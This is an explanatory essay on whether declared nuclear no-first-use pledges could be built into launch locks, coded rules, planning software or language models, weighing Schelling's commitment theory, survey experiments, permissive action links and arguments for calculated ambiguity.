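# Turning declared nuclear doctrines such as no first use into constraints on machines

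## No first use, war plans and machine constraints: what the terms mean

No first use (NFU) is a pledge by a nuclear-armed state never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. The state may still fight a conventional war and answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. China and India maintain such a pledge today. Each made it as a public statement to other governments, and political leaders, staff officers and missile crews would have to honour it.

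Armed forces now run much of their planning and warning on software, some of which uses artificial intelligence (AI). This raises the question of whether a promise like NFU could also constrain that software, so that it would block, or never propose, an action the government has publicly promised not to take. The question is still largely hypothetical, because there is no public evidence that any state has written an NFU pledge into its nuclear systems. Any answer has to draw on related evidence from archives, existing weapon software, warning systems, experiments with AI models and the record of what people did in crises.

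### What governments declare

NFU is one kind of declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when it would or would not use a weapon. Most declaratory policy is looser than NFU. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, the US Department of Defense wrote that the country "would only consider the use of nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies. Those circumstances need not include a nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a summary for Congress, interprets this to mean that a chemical, biological or even cyber attack might be grave enough.

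China's pledge is the strictest on record. China made it in 1964, after its first nuclear test, and has barely changed the wording since. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) repeats the commitment to "no-first-use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances".

India pledged no first use after its nuclear tests of May 1998. The government included the pledge in a draft doctrine in August 1999 and officially adopted it in January 2003 (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). India's Prime Minister's Office (2003) stated that the weapons "will only be used in retaliation against a nuclear attack" on India or on its troops elsewhere. In the same document, however, India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Read strictly, the doctrine therefore allows India to be the first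 to use nuclear weapons in a war.

The Indian and Chinese texts differ in their trigger condition, the event that must happen before a rule permits nuclear use. India's text names two such events and specifies where they must occur. China's requires only that someone else has used nuclear weapons first, and does not specify against whom.

The Soviet Union made an NFU pledge too, in 1982, when Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read it out at the United Nations on behalf of Leonid Brezhnev. Russia abandoned it in 1993, when its conventional forces were weak. In 1994, Russia and China each pledged not to use nuclear weapons first against the other. In January of that year, China also sent a draft NFU treaty to the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It renewed its call for a treaty in July 2024, but the other four have not taken it up.

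A "sole purpose" statement, often mentioned alongside NFU, holds that nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack. It does not settle who may fire first, because a government could hold to it and still leave itself room to strike missiles that it believed an enemy was about to launch. Joe Biden endorsed sole purpose as a presidential candidate in 2020, in a passage that the Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* quotes, saying that the arsenal's sole purpose should be "deterring—and, if necessary, retaliating against—a nuclear attack". Once in office, his administration rejected both policies. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that they "would result in an unacceptable level of risk" and called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the arsenal, which leaves room for other roles.

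Some governments prefer calculated ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving unclear what would trigger nuclear use. The aim is to make an adversary who doesn't know where the threshold is stay well away from it. The UK Ministry of Defence states in its August 2026 booklet *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* that Britain maintains "deliberate ambiguity about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would contemplate nuclear use. The United States has a similar policy and has never declared no first use.

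### What the forces have orders to do

Alongside its public doctrine, a nuclear-armed state has an operational plan, usually secret, that sets out what its forces would strike, when and on whose order. Governments admit that such plans exist but do not reveal what they contain. When India published its doctrine in 2003, the Prime Minister's Office also said that a cabinet committee had reviewed the targeting strategy and the "operating procedures for various stages of alert and launch", but it published neither.

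Plans can change while the declaratory policy stays the same, and the United States provided an example in 2026. In March Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate that there would be no formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. On August 5 he and Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, previewed a review that will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. Both men confirmed that the declaratory policy would not change, as Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. The review feeds into the president's employment guidance, which STRATCOM uses to draw up its plans. Colby said that the Pentagon would not publish the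 review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Congress must receive a summary of changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect.

The difference between pledge and plan matters for machines because engineers build targeting and planning software to serve the operational plan, and nothing obliges them to consult the foreign ministry's statements. A constraint copied from the public pledge might therefore be added to software built for a plan that does not match it. Whether pledges and plans have in fact diverged has to be checked in the archives.

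### From sensor report to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. American NC3 is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites some estimates that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

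If another country launches missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the launches and ground radars pick up the missiles in flight. An assessment system then combines the data to establish whether an attack is under way. It relies on "dual phenomenology", meaning it uses two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. A fault that affects only one type of sensor should therefore not be enough to produce a confident warning.

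People carry out the next steps, which the Congressional Research Service describes in a separate primer on launch authority. In an emergency conference, the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give the president their assessment of the attack and explain the options. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM to prepare an alternative. To order a strike, which requires no one else's agreement, the president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit", then sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. STRATCOM then prepares the weapons for launch. Officers must carry out legal orders, and doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation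 and changes than to a refusal.

A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to assess the information and decide. This time pressure comes largely from the option to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before any has exploded. A president is not required to use that option, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out, and American forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate.

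A first use by the United States would involve no incoming missiles or sensor report. The sequence would begin with a president choosing among options, perhaps during a conventional war that was going badly. A no-first-use pledge is meant to prevent this. A machine that enforced the pledge would have to determine that there had been no nuclear attack that would make the order a retaliation.

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In India the power belongs to a Political Council that the prime minister chairs, and in China nuclear units report to the Central Military Commission. A government may also choose pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, for instance if they lose contact with the capital. India announced in 2003 that it had approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation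 but did not say how they work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that the order passes down a chain of people in every known system, so no leader launches missiles directly.

### Four places for a constraint

A machine constraint is a lock, coded rule, limit on planning options or model instruction that blocks or requires an action. These four forms act at different points in the sequence.

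A physical lock on a weapon or its launcher keeps it inert until the right code arrives. Governments say little about their locks. China's State Council Information Office refers only to "reliable technical means" that, together with strict regulations, prevent unauthorised or accidental launch. A code lock checks only who is giving the order, so it would not stop a first strike ordered by the proper authority. To enforce NFU, the lock would need a key that became available only after a nuclear attack, which would be far harder to build.

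A hard-coded rule is an explicit instruction in a conventional computer program. For example, a line of code in the launch system could reject any order unless detonation sensors have registered a nuclear explosion on national territory. An engineer can read such a rule and, at least in principle, follow the path from input to output to see what the machine will do. Its weakness is that it relies entirely on the sensor data.

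Planners prepare the menu of options before anyone gives an order. If they left any first-strike plan out of the president's book, or set their planning software never to generate one, a president who wanted a first strike would have to request a plan and wait for it. This would slow a first strike but not prevent it, since STRATCOM could still draw up the plan. Even so, the omission could matter, because people under time pressure tend to choose from the options in front of them. American policy is currently moving the other way. Correll spoke of "expanding options" for the president.

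The newest place for a constraint is inside a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and, when it works as an agent, takes actions. Developers can give the model written instructions before each task ("propose no option that involves using nuclear weapons first"), or they can train it until it tends to behave that way without being told. Both methods are less transparent than a coded rule, because a trained model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numerical parameters, and a person who examines them generally cannot recover the rules they produce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, expects that it will be much harder to enforce what advanced AI agents must not do than to direct them toward specific tasks. This bears directly on NFU, because an NFU pledge is entirely a prohibition.

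Locks and coded rules would stop a leader who had already decided. Menus and language models would affect the decision itself by shaping what the leader and staff consider, and their influence would be harder to notice.

### Keeping to a doctrine

Fidelity is how closely the conduct of a machine or a person matches the stated doctrine. That conduct has to match both the wording and the purpose behind it, even under pressure, when time is short, reports conflict or a conventional war is being lost.

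No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so every NFU pledge has been kept to the letter, including the abandoned Soviet one. This is very weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis, because the wording of a pledge is easy to keep in quiet times.

A constraint can also follow the wording of a pledge but defeat its purpose. If an attack destroys the sensors or cuts their links, the coded rule that rejects launch orders until sensors register a nuclear explosion at home will keep blocking them. The state would still honor its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. But India, for one, couples its pledge with a promise that retaliation will be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage", and the deterrent rests on that promise. A machine that made retaliation impossible would therefore undermine half of the doctrine. A launch on a false warning is the reverse case,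 because everyone involved means to retaliate but the state has started a nuclear war.

A person or machine can be faithful to a doctrine only if the doctrine is definite enough. If a government says only that it would use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, a very wide range of conduct in a severe crisis would be consistent with that statement. No first use is a better test case for comparing people with machines because it is one of the few nuclear promises that someone could clearly break.

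### How close AI is to the decision

Nuclear defence has used automation since at least the late 1950s, when the United States began running the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that pooled data from hundreds of radars to coordinate the defence of North America against Soviet bombers (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, 2023). Early-warning systems are still semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could improve how they process and verify information and present it to leaders.

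*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and several nuclear powers have pledged to leave that decision to humans. The article lists more plausible uses, including predicting when parts will fail, planning the flight paths of cruise missiles, merging sensor data and offering commanders courses of action. How any particular country uses AI in nuclear command is not public. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. He worried more about indirect routes, such as an intelligence assessment that was drafted with a language model and later shaped nuclear planning without anyone saying so.

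By June 2026 this had changed only a little. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though they mentioned work on using it for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The department was focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. On this evidence, AI's role is much closer to advice and planning than to launch. If anyone tries to bind AI to a nuclear pledge, they are more likely to start with the menu of options and the language model than with the lock on the missile.

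Some people want to build nuclear pledges into machines, some want to keep them out, and others would leave restraint to human judgement. They disagree on six questions. Do nuclear pledges match the war plans? Can programmers turn a pledge into a rule that a computer can follow? Can a machine tell that an attack has begun? Do language models keep to a stated policy, and do human leaders and officers? Who can change the rule? Can an adversary check it?

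## The case for building a pledge into the machine

A no-first-use pledge does little good if the rival does not believe it. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, looked at how adversaries reacted to the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges. The evidence suggested that adversaries find a pledge credible only when relations are already fairly good, or when the pledging state's forces cannot use nuclear weapons first against them. A pledge alone is therefore unlikely to reassure a rival in a crisis, when relations are at their worst. But if rivals believe a pledge more readily when the state is unable to break it, a government could try to remove its own ability to use nuclear weapons first, and a machine constraint is one way to try.

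Nobody seems to have argued in print for encoding no first use itself, so the case has to draw on related work: a 1950s theory of bargaining, recent research on automated nuclear threats, the code locks on American warheads, and a proposal to put automatic barriers into command systems.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

The theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but hopes to get it for $16,000. If he just says that he won't go higher, a seller who knows what the house is worth to him will hold out. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more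 than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The bet works only if the buyer cannot get out of it and the seller can see that he cannot. Otherwise, as Schelling pointed out, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Some of Schelling's examples are mechanical, such as time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who can't open the truck, so the restriction protects the driver too.

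People also bind themselves against their own later wishes. Schelling (1980) mentions the dieter who bets that he will keep to his diet, and the smoker who goes on holiday in the wilds without cigarettes. A government that renounces first use in peacetime has a similar problem, because the temptation to break the pledge will come later, perhaps when its army is losing. Schelling doubted that any government has a firm policy for every contingency. Its decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and how forcefully particular advisers argue. A supporter of encoding could argue that a rule fixed in advance would make at least one decision depend less on such accidents.

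### Why a promise is harder to bind than a threat

Schelling's best-known examples are threats, while no first use is a promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he defined a threat as a party's statement that it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. "We will strike if you cross this line" is a threat when the strike would bring ruinous retaliation. A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other side welcomes, such as "we will not strike first".

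Promises usually come in exchange for something, but Schelling saw that a party can gain by making one unasked. If a criminal is ready to kill a witness to keep him quiet, the witness would want to be able to promise silence. Similarly, a country about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may want to renounce the weapon, if it can find a way, before a desperate enemy strikes while it still can. Schelling illustrated the point in his 1956 essay with company law. Corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, though it looks like a burden, because without it nobody could safely lend to them or sign a contract with them.

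Threats and pledges are both more believable when they leave less discretion. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying it out, because the other side will notice any loophole. The same advice applies to a pledge. An exception for "extreme circumstances", for example, would cover exactly the situation a rival fears.

Nuclear threats and promises of restraint pose very different engineering problems. To make a threat believable, a government needs one route to launch that will work however the leader feels on the day, but to make a promise of restraint believable, it has to close every route. A computer that blocks a launch order achieves little if a crew can disconnect the missile from it, or if another part of the force does not run the software.

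### What a believed pledge is worth

A small calculation shows why a government might accept such a restriction. Suppose two countries, A and B, are hostile. If A struck first, B would suffer 100 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale. If B struck first, it would suffer 60, because some of A's missiles would survive and hit back. Peace would do B no harm. Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that A will strike first.

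If B waits, its expected loss is 100 × *p*. If it strikes, its loss is 60 whatever A intended. B therefore does better to strike when it thinks A's first strike is more than 60% likely. At 70%, waiting has an expected loss of 70, so B attacks, even though it would much rather have had peace and A may never have meant to strike. If A can bring B's estimate down to 30%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 30 and B holds its fire, which spares A a nuclear attack and B the retaliation.

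For this to work, B's estimate only has to fall below the threshold, even if B does not trust A completely. The same calculation applies to A, which has a reason to strike if it believes that B is close to attacking out of fear. Schelling quotes General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, as saying in 1957 that Moscow would be much less likely to attack if it knew that the United States would not attack first.

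Schelling's own model is slightly more detailed. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack *h*, being surprised −*h*, and simultaneous attack 0. If *P* is the probability that the other side will attack, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better when *P* is below 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.4, the threshold is again 60%.

He found that fear does not feed on itself between two calculating players who both know the basic probabilities, although he had expected each side to grow more likely to attack because the other was afraid. Below the threshold, each can see that the other has no reason to strike, and worrying about the other's worries does not make an attack more likely. Above it, both attack. A pledge would therefore make an enormous difference between countries close to the threshold and none between countries far from it. But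 the countries close to it are also the ones that Talmadge, Michelini and Narang would expect to disbelieve a pledge unless it is backed by more than words.

Besides a deliberate decision to attack, Schelling's *P* includes the chance that a leader behaves irrationally or that somebody sends off the attacking force by mistake. A spoken pledge concerns only what the government intends, but a constraint in the launch system might also reduce the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised first strike.

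Once the model includes warning systems, one side's fear does increase the other's. A warning system can mistake an aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A country that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival more to fear. If B believed A's pledge, B could demand better evidence before reacting, which would make A safer.

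A country can also raise its rival's threshold for striking first by giving up the weapons best suited to surprise. Suppose A does this, so that B would lose 80 instead of 100 if A struck first. B's threshold then rises from 60% to 75%, since 60 is 75% of 80. Schelling advised a country in this position to reduce its own capacity for surprise, visibly and at its own expense if necessary. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they cannot do business until both have one. Schelling (2005) added in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first printed in 1960, that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, whether or not they trust each other.

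Schelling's remedy changes the forces themselves, which a rival can observe to some extent. But the rival may have no way to inspect code, which is a problem for the case for encoding a pledge. The attraction of code is that a country could keep all its weapons for retaliation and give up only the option of using them first.

### An experiment with automated threats

The closest experimental evidence on whether automation makes a nuclear commitment more believable comes from *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed enemy would have every reason to back out when the moment came, and the enemy knows it. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences, unless its programmers had made it take them into account. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom the paper quotes, calls this kind of automation perhaps the most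 extreme way for a government to tie its hands. The Soviet Union's partly automated Perimeter system was a step in this direction, although its purpose was retaliation.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. All of them read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the story, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

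In one version, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, Putin announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has switched the system on. Each member of the public read one version. Because there were so few MPs, each read both, in random order. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and whether Britain should join the intervention anyway.

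Automation made the threat more believable to the public. Respondents in the first sample put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the launch was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a difference of over 13 points and a sample of over 1,000 citizens in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August summary for a wider readership.

Automation had a less consistent effect on what people wanted Britain to do. In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. For the second sample, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

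The MPs showed a different pattern. They were about nine points more willing to back down when the threat was automated, but they did not find it more believable, putting the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented automatic system. The researchers call the effects meaningful but modest, and they advise NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch.

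The public's answers give some support to the case for encoding a pledge, because people apparently thought a machine less likely than a leader to back out of a commitment. They might think the same of a machine that blocks a first strike, but this evidence is indirect for no first use because both versions of the story contained a threat and no promise of restraint.

The MPs' answers could also be evidence against building a pledge into the machine. If they backed down because they were unsure what the machine would do, the same uncertainty would weaken a promise, which works only if the rival feels safer. Fear of accidents may likewise help a government coerce a rival, but it would not help reassure one. In the first sample, members of the public rated accidental Russian nuclear use over 13 points more likely when the launch was automated, though the MPs saw no significant difference.

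The story also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, something real governments would have to do for themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state might bluff about having automated its launches. A state could also bluff about a lock against first use, and its rival would find that claim harder to check, because spies can confirm an automatic threat by finding one working system but would have to rule out every way around a lock.

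A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe two versions of the same crisis, one in which the pledge rests on a leader's word and one in which it rests on a lock, and ask how likely a first strike is. Ideally they would ask officials in countries that have to judge such pledges. Without such a test, nobody knows whether encoding a pledge would reassure anyone, or by how much.

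### The locks on American warheads

Hardware that restrains nuclear use already exists. Since the early 1960s, the United States has increasingly fitted its nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon's arming circuits off until someone enters the right code. A thief or a disobedient crew without the code cannot set off the weapon as designed.

Early PALs were electromechanical switches, some of which accepted a single four-digit code. Crews of certain aircraft entered the code through a cockpit controller. Later PALs are electronic. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, the user must enter two different codes at once or close together, so that no single person can arm a weapon, and the codes usually change regularly. Some weapons also disable critical parts if someone tampers with the weapon.

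The United States adopted the locks to guard against unauthorised use of its own weapons, not to keep a promise to an enemy. It had placed nuclear weapons on NATO aircraft that were flown by foreign pilots and ready to take off at short notice. Citizendium's encyclopedia article *Permissive Action Link* quotes an account in which seeing these fully operational weapons revived interest in an arming lock, because the pilots were essentially free to take off with or without authorisation. The pilots' training and orders already set out what they were forbidden to do, but the lock meant that Washington no longer had to rely on their obedience alone.

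A supporter of encoding can point to this history, in which a nuclear-armed government put a device between its forces and their own weapons because it did not think rules and loyalty were enough. The government accepted some risk that the device would fail or cause delay at the worst moment. The locks resemble the truck that its driver cannot open, because bribing or threatening a pilot is useless if the pilot does not have the code.

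Permissive action links (PALs) are only a partial precedent, however, because they enforce authorisation, not doctrine. If the president orders a first strike, the codes go out with the order. PALs also give the president more control over subordinates and allies, whereas a no-first-use lock would take the most important decision of the office away from the president who ordered it and from every successor for as long as it stayed in place.

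Another component of American weapons, the environmental sensing device, is a little closer to a no-first-use lock. It blocks detonation until the weapon has gone through a certain series of physical events, such as the forces of its own flight, so it does depend on a trigger condition. But these events happen to the weapon itself, and a few simple instruments on board can register them. A no-first-use lock would have to respond to an event somewhere else in the world.

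### Firebreaks in command systems

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association makes the closest current proposal in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on putting automated "firebreaks" into advanced command systems to disallow AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Kimball treats these as separate steps and does not suggest writing the sole-purpose rule into the firebreaks. Combining them would produce something close to an encoded pledge, although the rule would still need an explicit ban on firing first.

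Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will too readily trust lists of options from an algorithm. A firebreak in the planning software could keep nuclear first use off such lists. This would be much less demanding than locking the weapons, because the software would not need to detect a nuclear explosion, and retaliatory forces would remain ready.

By Schelling's logic, a restriction that the leader can lift with a phone call would do little to reassure a rival. Its benefit would be mostly at home, where it would stop a program from steering tired staff towards an option that their government had publicly renounced.

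## The case for keeping a pledge out of the machine

Even a filter in the planning software would be a mistake if declaratory policy is essentially a message. On this view, a government words its doctrine to influence rivals, allies and voters, and may leave it vague on purpose. A programmer who turns the doctrine into a rule has to remove the vagueness, which may remove much of that influence. The officials and scholars who defend vague doctrines wrote about public policy, not software, so applying their arguments to machines requires a further inference.

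The 1991 Gulf War shows how far a public message can differ from the decision behind it. Scott Sagan's *The Commitment Trap* (2000) reconstructs the episode from memoirs and transcripts. In January, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately left Iraq's foreign minister with the impression that the response could be nuclear. Yet Bush had already ruled out nuclear retaliation at a private Camp David meeting in December 1990. Planning software that relied on the public warnings might have proposed nuclear strikes to a president who had decided against them.

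### Why governments stay vague

Baker coined the term "calculated ambiguity" for this policy. In 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen said that it kept adversaries with chemical or biological weapons "unsure of what our response would be". The UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy Booklet* similarly says that ambiguity serves "to complicate the calculations of a potential aggressor". NATO has no declaratory policy of its own and relies on those of its three nuclear members. According to BASIC, a British think tank, the alliance welcomes the contradictions between these policies because they help in "ensuring uncertainty in the mind of any aggressor".

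France is the most explicit about keeping its nuclear doctrine ambiguous. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) recounts that Charles de Gaulle deliberately left the country's "vital interests" undefined. Macron kept to this policy in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), saying that France's red lines are not legible and should not be.

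Vagueness also helps when a rival may not believe a threat because carrying it out would be suicidal. Mazzone (2025) traces calculated ambiguity to Schelling's answer to this problem, the threat that leaves something to chance. A leader who would never calmly choose nuclear war can still let a crisis become dangerous enough that one might start, and even a small chance of that may deter. An encoded no-first-use rule is meant to reduce the chance of first use to zero.

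It is hard to establish how well ambiguity works. Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons in 1991, and the head of its military intelligence later said that Saddam had expected a nuclear response. Sagan is sceptical of this account because it suited the regime to present itself as the victim of nuclear threats. Washington had also threatened to overthrow Saddam, which may have worried him more. Bush had warned Iraq against chemical or biological attacks, terrorism, and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq went ahead with the last two.

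### The commitment trap

Sagan argues against calculated ambiguity because a vague threat can bind the leader who makes it, a problem he calls the "commitment trap". A threat adds to deterrence because the leader would lose credibility, at home and abroad, by failing to carry it out. But if the rival attacks anyway, the same concern for credibility pushes the leader towards a nuclear strike that he would otherwise have rejected. Because both effects come from this concern, a government cannot gain the extra deterrence without accepting the extra danger.

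Sagan's best example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning did not commit him to any particular action, but when the missiles turned up in October he felt he had to respond, and he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care."

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagreed with Sagan in a 2009 exchange quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009). He asked how there could be a trap when nobody had promised a nuclear response, and he could not believe that a president would order one for the sake of reputation. The Center replied that Tertrais relied on reputation himself when he warned that allies would lose faith in American guarantees.

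The Cuban missile crisis counts against Tertrais's first point, since Kennedy's warnings were vague and he felt bound by them anyway. But he responded with a naval blockade, not a nuclear strike. In 1991 Bush did not use nuclear weapons when Iraq sponsored terrorism and set fire to the oil fields. The pressure Sagan describes seems real, but these cases do not show that it would be strong enough to cause a nuclear strike. Sagan thought it would be decisive only after a serious attack.

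To the extent that the trap exists, it is a reason to encode a pledge. A president whose system would not allow a first strike could say so to anyone who demanded one.

### Stopping one step short

A rival that knows the threshold for nuclear use also knows what it can do safely. Reid Pauly, a political scientist quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *The EU welcomes France’s nuclear turn, but questions remain*, says that a clear red line shows an adversary "exactly how far they can go". Tertrais made the same complaint about no first use, arguing that adversaries who took the pledge seriously would conclude that "they could do anything to the United States or its allies" without risking a nuclear response. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the Obama administration declined to adopt sole purpose because it could imagine "a narrow range of contingencies"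 in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack. The first Trump administration also rejected sole purpose.

Suppose a nuclear-armed country, A, protects an ally, and a rival, B, wants an island that belongs to the ally. Harassing ships near the island would gain B 5 units on an arbitrary scale. Bombing A's air bases with conventional missiles and then invading would gain B 40, after subtracting its military losses. B would lose 1,000 if A responded with nuclear weapons.

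While A's policy is ambiguous, B puts the chance of a nuclear response at 0.1% for harassment and 10% for invasion. The expected losses are 1 and 100, so B harasses the ships but does not invade. If A then installs a lock that allows nuclear use only after a nuclear attack, and B believes the lock works, invasion no longer carries any nuclear risk and gains B the full 40. B therefore invades, keeping its own nuclear warheads in storage, where A's satellites can see them, to avoid opening the lock.

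A spoken pledge might not have had this result. If B saw a 5% chance that A would break its word, the expected loss from invading would be 50, still more than the gain. Sagan, who favours no first use, relies on this kind of doubt. In his 2009 article, to which Tertrais was responding, he argues that declaratory policy shapes expectations "even if some residual uncertainty remains", and that it is "not about making 'promises' about future restraint". A reliable lock would remove the doubt that lets a pledge coexist with some deterrence of conventional attack, which is awkward for anyone who wants to encode a pledge.

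A spoken pledge that B doubted by only 5% would also calm most fears of a surprise attack. But work by Talmadge, Michelini and Narang suggests that rivals believe pledges least when relations are bad, so B's doubt could be far above 5% in a crisis. The choice is then between a pledge that may not reassure B and a lock that may encourage an invasion.

If B learned the details of a coded rule, it could exploit them too. For example, if only a nuclear explosion on A's territory triggered the rule, B could destroy A's fleet at sea with a nuclear weapon without triggering it.

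The example leaves out what A could do without nuclear weapons. Sagan wanted the United States to replace calculated ambiguity with a commitment to "prompt and devastating conventional retaliation". If A could reliably inflict a further 50 units of conventional damage on B, B would not gain by invading, with or without the lock. The danger of a known threshold therefore depends on the conventional balance, and it is greatest for a country that expects to lose a conventional war.

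Ambiguity carries its own risks in a crisis, because a rival that does not know where the threshold for nuclear use lies may cross it by accident. BASIC argues that unnecessary ambiguity makes a nuclear exchange more likely. *No First Use FAQs*, from Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues that pledges would remove some of the pressure to strike first. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review accepts part of the case against ambiguity, warning that the United States might "unknowingly cross a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold" of an adversary, but it keeps America's own threshold unclear.

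Ambiguity is also hard to maintain when many people speak for a government. During the Gulf War a US Marine commander told a reporter that the response to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible". He later admitted he had made this up.

### What allies fear

Some countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's for protection, and several have objected strongly to no first use. In 2016, when Barack Obama was considering a pledge, the office of Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, called to object. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official whom the Heritage Foundation quotes, recalled that the objection "had almost everything to do with China". Obama's secretaries of state, defense and energy also opposed the pledge. Physics Today's *US officials express opposition to Obama's "no first use" nuclear proposal* (2016) reports that they worried allies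 might feel the need to develop their own nuclear weapons.

Allies including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia lobbied again in 2021, when Joe Biden was reviewing nuclear policy, as Sevastopulo reported in *Allies lobby Biden to prevent shift to 'no first use' of nuclear arms* (2021). DW's *US allies fret Biden may change nuclear policy* (2021) reported that some expected Biden to leave the policy alone, but many worried that he would adopt sole purpose. The review rejected both no first use and sole purpose, partly because some allies are "particularly vulnerable to attacks with non-nuclear means".

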